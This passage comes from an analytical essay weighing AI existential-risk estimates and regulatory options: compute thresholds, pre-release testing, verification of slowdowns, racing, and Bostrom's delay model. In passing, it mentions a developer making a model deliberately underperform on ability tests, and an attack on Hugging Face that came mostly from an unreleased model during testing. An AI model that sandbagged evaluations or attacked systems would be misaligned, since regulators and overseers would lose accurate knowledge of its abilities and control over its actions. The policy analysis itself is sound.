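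His estimate is one person's judgement, and it is much higher than most survey answers. Part of the gap comes from wording, because the 2026 panel's definition of a catastrophe excludes an AI takeover that kills less than a tenth of humanity. He may also have seen more evidence than most of the people surveyed. But his years of work on this danger make his opinion both better informed and less independent, since people who already found the danger plausible were more likely to choose that career.

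### How to combine the pathways

A total estimate has to cover every pathway. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his six premises because all of them have to be true for AI to take power permanently. Pathways combine differently, because one is enough. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is one minus the chance of avoiding them all:

$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)(1-p_4)$$

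Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 5% from loss of control, 0.5% from military escalation, 1% from misuse and 3% from gradual disempowerment. Then

$$P = 1 - 0.95 \times 0.995 \times 0.99 \times 0.97 \approx 0.092$$

The total is 9.2%, less than the 9.5% sum of the four numbers, because adding them counts futures with two catastrophes twice.

Real pathways are not independent. A reckless race, for example, could lead companies to release unsafe models, armies to automate too much and governments to ignore lost jobs. Suppose such a race occurs in one future out of ten and makes every pathway ten times as likely as its average, while the other nine futures are safe. The four averages are unchanged, but the total falls to about 7% because more of the catastrophes occur in the same futures, and a future with several catastrophes counts only once.

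However the risks are connected, the total can't be lower than the largest single figure, here 5%, or higher than the sum, 9.5%. Shared causes therefore make little difference when one risk is much larger than the rest, but far more when there are many medium-sized risks. The experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. If they all tended to occur together, it could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined chance, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated.

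People can also underestimate the total if they overlook shared causes when they estimate each pathway. Someone who assumes peace when estimating the risk of losing control of AI will leave out the chance that a war leads governments to deploy unsafe systems. Correcting that mistake raises the estimate for that pathway and usually the total.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

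Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They accept that waiting for proof could mean waiting too long, but point out that governments have to prioritize and, for example, don't spend much effort on the risk of alien invasion.

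Estimates of the probability of an AI takeover rest on personal judgement, because there are no past takeovers to count, as an insurer counts house fires, and no tested theory that predicts them. Narayanan and Kapoor think putting a number on this judgement makes speculation look like measurement.

It is also very hard to find out who is good at such judgements. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.01%. Ten years without a catastrophe are 90.4% likely if the first is right and 99.9% likely if the second is, so such a decade would barely help us tell which forecaster to believe. The tournament's results support Narayanan and Kapoor here, since success on short-range questions didn't identify whom to believe about the long run. Christiano's 50% estimate is easier to test, because three years of full-speed development without a takeover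 would favour an estimate of 1% over his by about two to one.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can check who predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to publish forecasts about next year's models, but it doesn't do much to support estimates of extinction risk.

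The more persuasive reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. A government that passes no law is acting as if the risk were small enough to leave alone. Aryeh Englander similarly argued, in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, that if the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. Englander favours policies that would be worthwhile across a range of estimates.

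Deciding whether to regulate AI may not require a precise probability of extinction. Suppose a rule would cost \$100 billion, and we value each of eight billion lives at \$1 million. The rule is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 80,000. A government would only have to judge whether the reduction exceeds that threshold.

But with stakes this high, this reasoning would justify or rule out almost any rule, because it requires only a tiny chance that the rule would help or make things worse. A legislator choosing between two bills needs to know whether each would raise or lower the risk, and the surveys of existential risk didn't cover that. The surveys are still a reason to take the danger seriously.

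### The charge of regulatory capture

Many critics think the warnings serve the people who make them. David Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily comply with. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Sacks expects any AI agency to create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. (The DMV is the office, notorious for its queues, where Americans get driving licences.)

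Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting firms below a certain size. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though all of them must follow food safety rules. The exemptions are a good answer to concerns about startups, but a weaker one to the charge that rules would protect today's leaders from a large new rival, which would soon outgrow the exemption.

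Trump is suspicious for a different reason. According to Garekar, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump and Sacks can't both be right about the same rules, because rules that bankrupted Anthropic would not protect its market.

Large companies have supported regulation that suited them, but questionable motives don't mean the danger is unreal. Cigarettes were deadly when Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that put tobacco under the US Food and Drug Administration. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its limits on advertising would help the leading brand.

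A doubtful motive matters most when we have to take someone's word. Pachocki's warning about recursive self-improvement rests partly on OpenAI's internal results, and Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's study of its research. A financial interest is a good reason to ask for outside checks in such cases, but it matters much less for arguments anyone can examine, such as the calculation that a company can't pay for damage greater than its value.

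People who dismiss the danger also have financial interests, which don't refute their arguments either. Jensen Huang, who calls the risks overblown, runs Nvidia, whose chip sales might fall in a slowdown, and Sacks is a technology investor. Hinton and Bengio have warned of the danger for years, and neither runs a frontier AI company, so the desire to shut out rivals can't explain all the alarm.

### The charge of hoax or panic

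Trump called the matter a hoax while speaking by phone to Huang, who was on stage at a conference. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said. A hoax requires people to make claims they know are false, but the surveys suggest that many researchers believe what they say. The median answer to Grace's main question was 5% in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and was still 5% a year later. If publicity or company lobbying had created the concern, we would expect the figure to have risen in between.

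About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and slightly more preferred faster progress (38%) than slower progress (35%). More than half also thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

The public is sometimes less alarmed than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did \$100 billion of damage. Members of the public put it at 35%, experts at 62% and superforecasters at 70%.

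In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) makes a more careful case against rushed regulation. He argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI's dangers, and that governments should regulate its uses in medicine, commerce or defence instead of treating it as one technology. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, has likewise pointed out that no law exempts AI companies from the rules on dangerous products, though she would welcome new laws too.

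Most of Lind's argument concerns the remedy, so someone could think a takeover quite likely and still agree with him that hasty laws are bad laws. His approach would work best for harm that occurs in a particular industry. It is less suited to the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test, before anyone had used the model in any industry. Lind is also sceptical of self-regulation, because most of its successes come from fields where failures do little harm, and this is an argument against the voluntary accord the White House chose.

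### Engineers as judges of society

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argues that computer scientists are poor judges of what technology does to society. He says they concentrate on how AI works and neglect the laws, institutions and physical limits that would constrain it.

This is a reasonable objection to the survey of AI researchers. Their training does not cover how governments respond to accidents or how wars start, and several pathways depend on these questions. The superforecasters, who were used to predicting politics and economics as well as technology, gave lower estimates, which also fits Mueller's view.

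But general knowledge of society isn't enough either. The superforecasters misjudged AI's progress more badly than the experts did. Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee familiarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree* found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Mueller's objection is also weaker against the gradual disempowerment argument, which is about taxes, wages and voting.

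### Attention for present harms

Other critics accept that AI could one day be extremely dangerous but want policymakers to deal first with harms that are already happening. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommended this because time and money are limited. It also argued that superintelligence was remote because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary technician. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. After that result, the assurance that there is plenty of time no longer holds, though the argument about limited resources is unaffected.

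Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms, in experiments published in 2025. They showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern.

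The experiments are good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't crowd out people's other worries, but they don't test whether it crowds out other work. It could, because a parliamentary committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, and a laboratory that spends its safety budget on preventing a takeover can't spend the same money on reducing bias.

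## Whether regulation would lower the risk

As a made-up example, suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 10% without binding rules and 7% with them. The lack of binding rules would then account for 3 of the 10 percentage points.

But the 7% could be an average of two different outcomes. If the regulated companies stay ahead, the rules halve the risk from 10% to 5%. If the rules slow those companies so much that less careful developers overtake them, the risk rises to 15%. With a 20% chance of being overtaken, the average is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. With a 50% chance, the average is 10%, so the rules don't change the overall risk. With a 60% chance, it is 11%, so the rules increase the risk. Premise 5, that binding rules would lower the probability of catastrophe, therefore depends on what unregulated developers do as well as on how the rules change the companies that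 obey them.

### What each kind of rule could do

| Rule | Where it could help most | Where it would help little |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests, with power to block release | Misuse of released models | Accidents during training and testing |
| Liability for damage | Smaller accidents and cyberattacks | Disasters too large for any company to pay for |
| Limits on computing power | Loss of control of the largest new models | Efficient models that need few chips |
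| A pause or ban | Every pathway that requires more capable AI | Dangers from existing models |
| A treaty with inspections | Races between countries, and preventive war | Secret programmes that inspectors can't find |

None of these rules targets gradual disempowerment, though a pause would postpone it.

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that a qualified outsider should test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a release only if it posed unacceptable risks in one of those four areas. The testers could work for a public agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration, or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

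The power to control model releases would help most against misuse, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

Test results are also uncertain. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) imagines a test that an AI system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk would pass five such tests about once in 3,000 attempts. But a system with a 20% risk would pass all five about a third of the time, and one with a 10% risk would pass 59% of the time. Such tests would catch an obviously dangerous model but would seldom show whether a promising one was safe enough.

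Amodei admits that under a fixed list of safety requirements, such as those in Anthropic's own voluntary policy, requirements that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the compliance work while the list omits some of the biggest dangers. A company can rewrite its policy in weeks, but a legislature can't change a law that quickly. This is a good reason to let an agency update the tests, although that gives the agency more discretion.

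The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that tests before release can keep up with a technology as flexible as AI. He proposes that American laboratories keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and accidents for a government body to inspect in confidence. Officials could demand changes before a problem became a crisis, as bank supervisors can. These inspections would cover work inside the laboratory, which a test before release may miss.

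Liability law could also reduce the risk more than it does now. If the law made developers buy insurance, insurers would have their own reason to inspect them. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for extreme risks while they can still afford to.

Another approach, described in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026), is to restrict what AI systems can access and require human approval for some actions. A law could make these limits mandatory, but customers would resist them because an agent is more useful when it can read their email and search the internet.

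Andrea Miotti (2026) argues for an outright ban on superintelligence before there is another warning shot in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. A ban on training is difficult because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, so the ban has to use a substitute such as computing power.

Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a temporary pause. If together they became ten times as effective each year (an invented figure), the first big training run after a two-year pause could be a hundred times as effective as the last one before it. Society would have had no chance to learn from the models in between. A pause that came too early might also seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later pause when they needed it more.

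### Why computing thresholds weaken

Computing power appeals to regulators because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and because large amounts require many expensive chips. California's law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching that threshold takes about 32,000 chips running for three months.

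Better algorithms reduce how many chips are needed to reach a given capability. The table uses three estimates of yearly improvement: the older standard figure, the one from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and the top of MIRI's range.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11,000 | 3,500 |
| 6-fold | 5,300 | 880 |
| 60-fold | 530 | 9 |

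A reader of the MIRI post objected that its high estimate depends on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used a great deal of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. The rate a regulator should expect depends on how efficiently the first dangerous model is trained. If the training is wasteful, others will soon match the model with far less computing power. If it is already efficient, the lower rates are more realistic. Even at the lowest rate, an organization with a ninth of the chips could match the model after two years. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but the law would then cover more and more universities and small companies.

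This is already a practical problem. After Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this really bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal would let researchers publish new algorithms freely, on the assumption that inspectors would watch every group of computers large enough to exploit them. Another forum user replied that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. The threshold might therefore still cover the most capable models, though probably not for long.

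A law could instead define frontier models by ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests into one scale, which allows comparisons between models that have no tests in common. But a developer learns the score only after training, and could make a model underperform on purpose. Using both measures would make sense, with a computing threshold for notifying the government before training and a score for deciding which duties apply afterwards.

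Under Pachocki's proposal for common limits, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. A slowdown would then last as long as the safety work took, so nobody would have to choose its length in advance.

### How countries could check a slowdown

Countries are unlikely to accept such limits unless they can check that their rivals do too. Koonin argues that AI is harder to check than any earlier dangerous technology. Nuclear programmes need reactors or enrichment plants, which satellites and air samples can reveal. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but a programme may still leave traces, such as suspicious DNA orders or a campaign to vaccinate a country's own people. AI leaves no such traces, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. In Koonin's example, someone could train a model with 70 billion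 parameters (adjustable numbers) on rented computers, and outsiders could not tell the work from weather forecasting.

He is right about models of that size, but most people worry about larger ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that frontier models may continue to need very large data centres, which are relatively easy to monitor. Outsiders can also tell whether the chips are running, because an idle data centre uses much less electricity. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI when dangerous systems were about to appear, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that their biggest AI centres were idle. This would be expensive, because idle centres couldn't serve customers either.

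In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose letting companies keep their chips running and checking what the chips are used for. Each company would log every job and how much chip time the job used, and publish a breakdown. In their example, research on more capable models falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers. They concede that the basic version would not withstand companies with a strong reason to cheat, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. A cap on the share of computing power used for this research would not be enough by itself, because a company that more than tripled its chips could do as much of the research as before.

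Some of the necessary data may soon be public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how a company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. But even full access may not settle a dispute. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained uncertain. Inspectors from a rival country and their hosts would find it even harder to agree.

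Koonin therefore prefers narrow agreements, for example against using AI to design biological weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He models them on the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Screening could stop a terrorist no matter which country's AI gave the advice, although AI might design sequences that current databases don't recognize.

### Aviation safety and the Biological Weapons Convention

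Aviation is the most encouraging precedent for regulating AI companies. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft in 1926. Today regulators must approve an airliner's design before the manufacturer can sell it, and they can ground the plane later. After two British Comet jets broke up in the air in 1954, investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and pressurized it repeatedly until the metal failed. They published the results, and other manufacturers learned from them. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines and instruments account for part of that decline.

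Aviation also shows how a good system can fail. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. One of the planes crashed in October 2018, and regulators let the others keep flying. A second crashed less than five months later, bringing the death toll to 346. Private testers of AI models could become just as close to the companies they test.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that a country can join a treaty and secretly break it. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.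 Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and would expose commercial and defence secrets. No government openly claims a right to such weapons today, so the ban probably had some effect.

An AI company that sells to the public is much like an aircraft manufacturer, because a regulator can shut it out of a market it needs. Koonin objects that a laboratory could move abroad, but it would still need chips, electricity and customers, many of which the United States and Europe could deny it. A secret government laboratory is in much the same position as the Soviet one. History therefore gives more support to domestic rules for companies than to a treaty without inspections.

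AI is still harder to regulate than aviation. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so what investigators learn from a crash stays useful, but a lesson from one AI model may be out of date within a year. An AI accident might also threaten humanity, which no plane crash could.

### Racing now to be careful later

If careful developers slow down, less careful ones may take the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should build a comfortable lead, partly so that it could slow down at the critical moment and spend the extra time on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that his essay has reportedly influenced US policy circles.

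Bostrom gives a reason to save time for caution until a dangerous system exists. Safety research may advance fastest then, because researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. A month of caution at that stage could help as much as several months now. He also likes the idea of a leading company using its own lead for this caution, because that requires no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

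However, a company may not be able to use all of its country's lead for safety work. If the best American company were twelve months ahead of China but only one month ahead of its closest American rival, it could spend one month on extra safety before the rival passed it. To use the other eleven, the United States would need a rule or an agreement that bound both companies. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over the project, which would solve this problem but concentrate a great deal of power. So even the argument for racing depends on some public control over AI companies before the race ends.

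Koonin objects that closed states could secretly ignore an AI agreement that democracies would follow openly. He therefore treats American leadership as a goal in itself and calls rules that slow only the West "strategic abdication".

Abiri replies that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow development a lot, and being first brings more security than it destroys.

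The American lead may not last. Abiri reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Some of this narrowing was inevitable, because the best models were approaching the maximum score. A short lead could matter more in an intelligence explosion, when a few months might bring years of progress. But the leader would have to keep its models from being stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where companies at the top level can resist the best-resourced governments.

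In discussing the burden of regulation, Abiri cites a British scheme that lets financial firms test new products under supervision and has cut the average time to authorization by 40%. The US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These examples show that regulation can be faster when it is run well, but ten months would still be a very long wait for an AI developer. Abiri also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than \$50 billion a year.

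His Chinese example is more persuasive. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months during a mandatory security assessment, so American companies would not be the only ones burdened by regulation. None of this helps the case for a pause, though, because the purpose of a pause is to slow development.

Abiri has the least evidence on security, the question that matters most, because no country has yet won such a race. He expects dangerous abilities to spread quickly to adversaries, while Koonin stresses what a leading country gains in intelligence and military planning. Both could be right, because a country can benefit from a model it keeps secure and be harmed by one that it publishes or that is stolen. Strict rules on protecting models should therefore appeal to both sides, and Amodei and Koonin each recommend better protection.

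### Power over AI companies

An authority that can stop dangerous models could also punish a company for its politics. Amodei therefore wants safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The secret letter that shut down two of his company's models shows that the worry is realistic. Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they supervise, as the FAA did with Boeing.

Bostrom fears that a moratorium could make outcomes worse. If it exempted national security, the most advanced work could move into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. If governments enforced it everywhere, the enforcement system might lead towards a worldwide totalitarian state. Such a state could itself be an existential catastrophe, so rules that reduced the risk of losing control of AI could increase the risk that the people in charge of it would hold unchecked power.

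Published reasons, appeals to the courts and several competing testers would make abuse harder. An expiry date would help against Bostrom's other fear, that a short pause could become a permanent ban, but an expiry date could also end a pause before the danger had passed.

### The cost of delay

Slowing AI could lead to more deaths by delaying cures. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

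In his simplest model, the average person alive today has 40 years left. Superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, but it might instead kill everyone at once, with probability $x$. It raises average life expectancy if

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad x < 97\%$$

If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

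That model assumes that people must choose between building superintelligence now and never building it. They could also wait while safety research reduced the risk. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, the wait that maximizes life expectancy is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the risk of catastrophe today and $r$ is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after superintelligence are $m_0 = 1/40$ and $m_1 = 1/1400$. If the formula gives a negative number, the best wait is zero. The table shows some results.

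| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if the risk is 20% today | Best wait if it is 50% today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Under a model designed to account for the downsides of delay, waiting for years is thus often the best choice, as long as the time makes AI safer. A rule that delays AI without helping safety research falls in the top row, where waiting isn't worthwhile.

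The formula probably overstates the harm of delay. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, but 170,000 deaths a day works out to about one in 130 a year. At that rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. That figure is somewhat too high, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

Bostrom also counts only people alive now. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside a planned analysis of how to minimize existential risk. Anyone who cares about future generations has a reason to wait longer, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing. One reader complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole truth but thinks it could be part of a better one. In *Full speed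 ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Governments could also save lives without speeding up frontier AI, by approving drugs faster. Amodei says that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, and wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. But the benefits of AI make any long pause hard to sustain. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and programmers to oppose one, and these groups include far more voters than weapons scientists did.

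### Agreements between rivals

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries can avoid a race if they cooperate. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing assume and change them in steps. The table shows one country's payoff in each case.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of racing and doubts about domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
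| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, racing is still at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does. Their criticisms of racing are therefore not enough by themselves, and the argument depends on the last step. In the third row, holding back is better if the chance $p$ that the rival also holds back satisfies

$$5p > 3p + 1(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

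Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers matters, so the one-third is an illustration. But it shows why inspections are valuable, since they can make each side confident enough to hold back without complete trust.

If sanctions made any country that raced lose more than 1 unit, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that few people have proposed penalties strong enough, and it is hard to imagine who could impose them on both the United States and China.

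Cold War rivals managed to cooperate, while Koonin points to decades of broken promises on climate change. Countries that burn fossil fuels keep most of the benefit and share the damage with the rest of the world. But a country that lost control of its own AI would probably be among the first to suffer, so countries have a selfish reason to keep an agreement, provided their leaders believe the danger is real.
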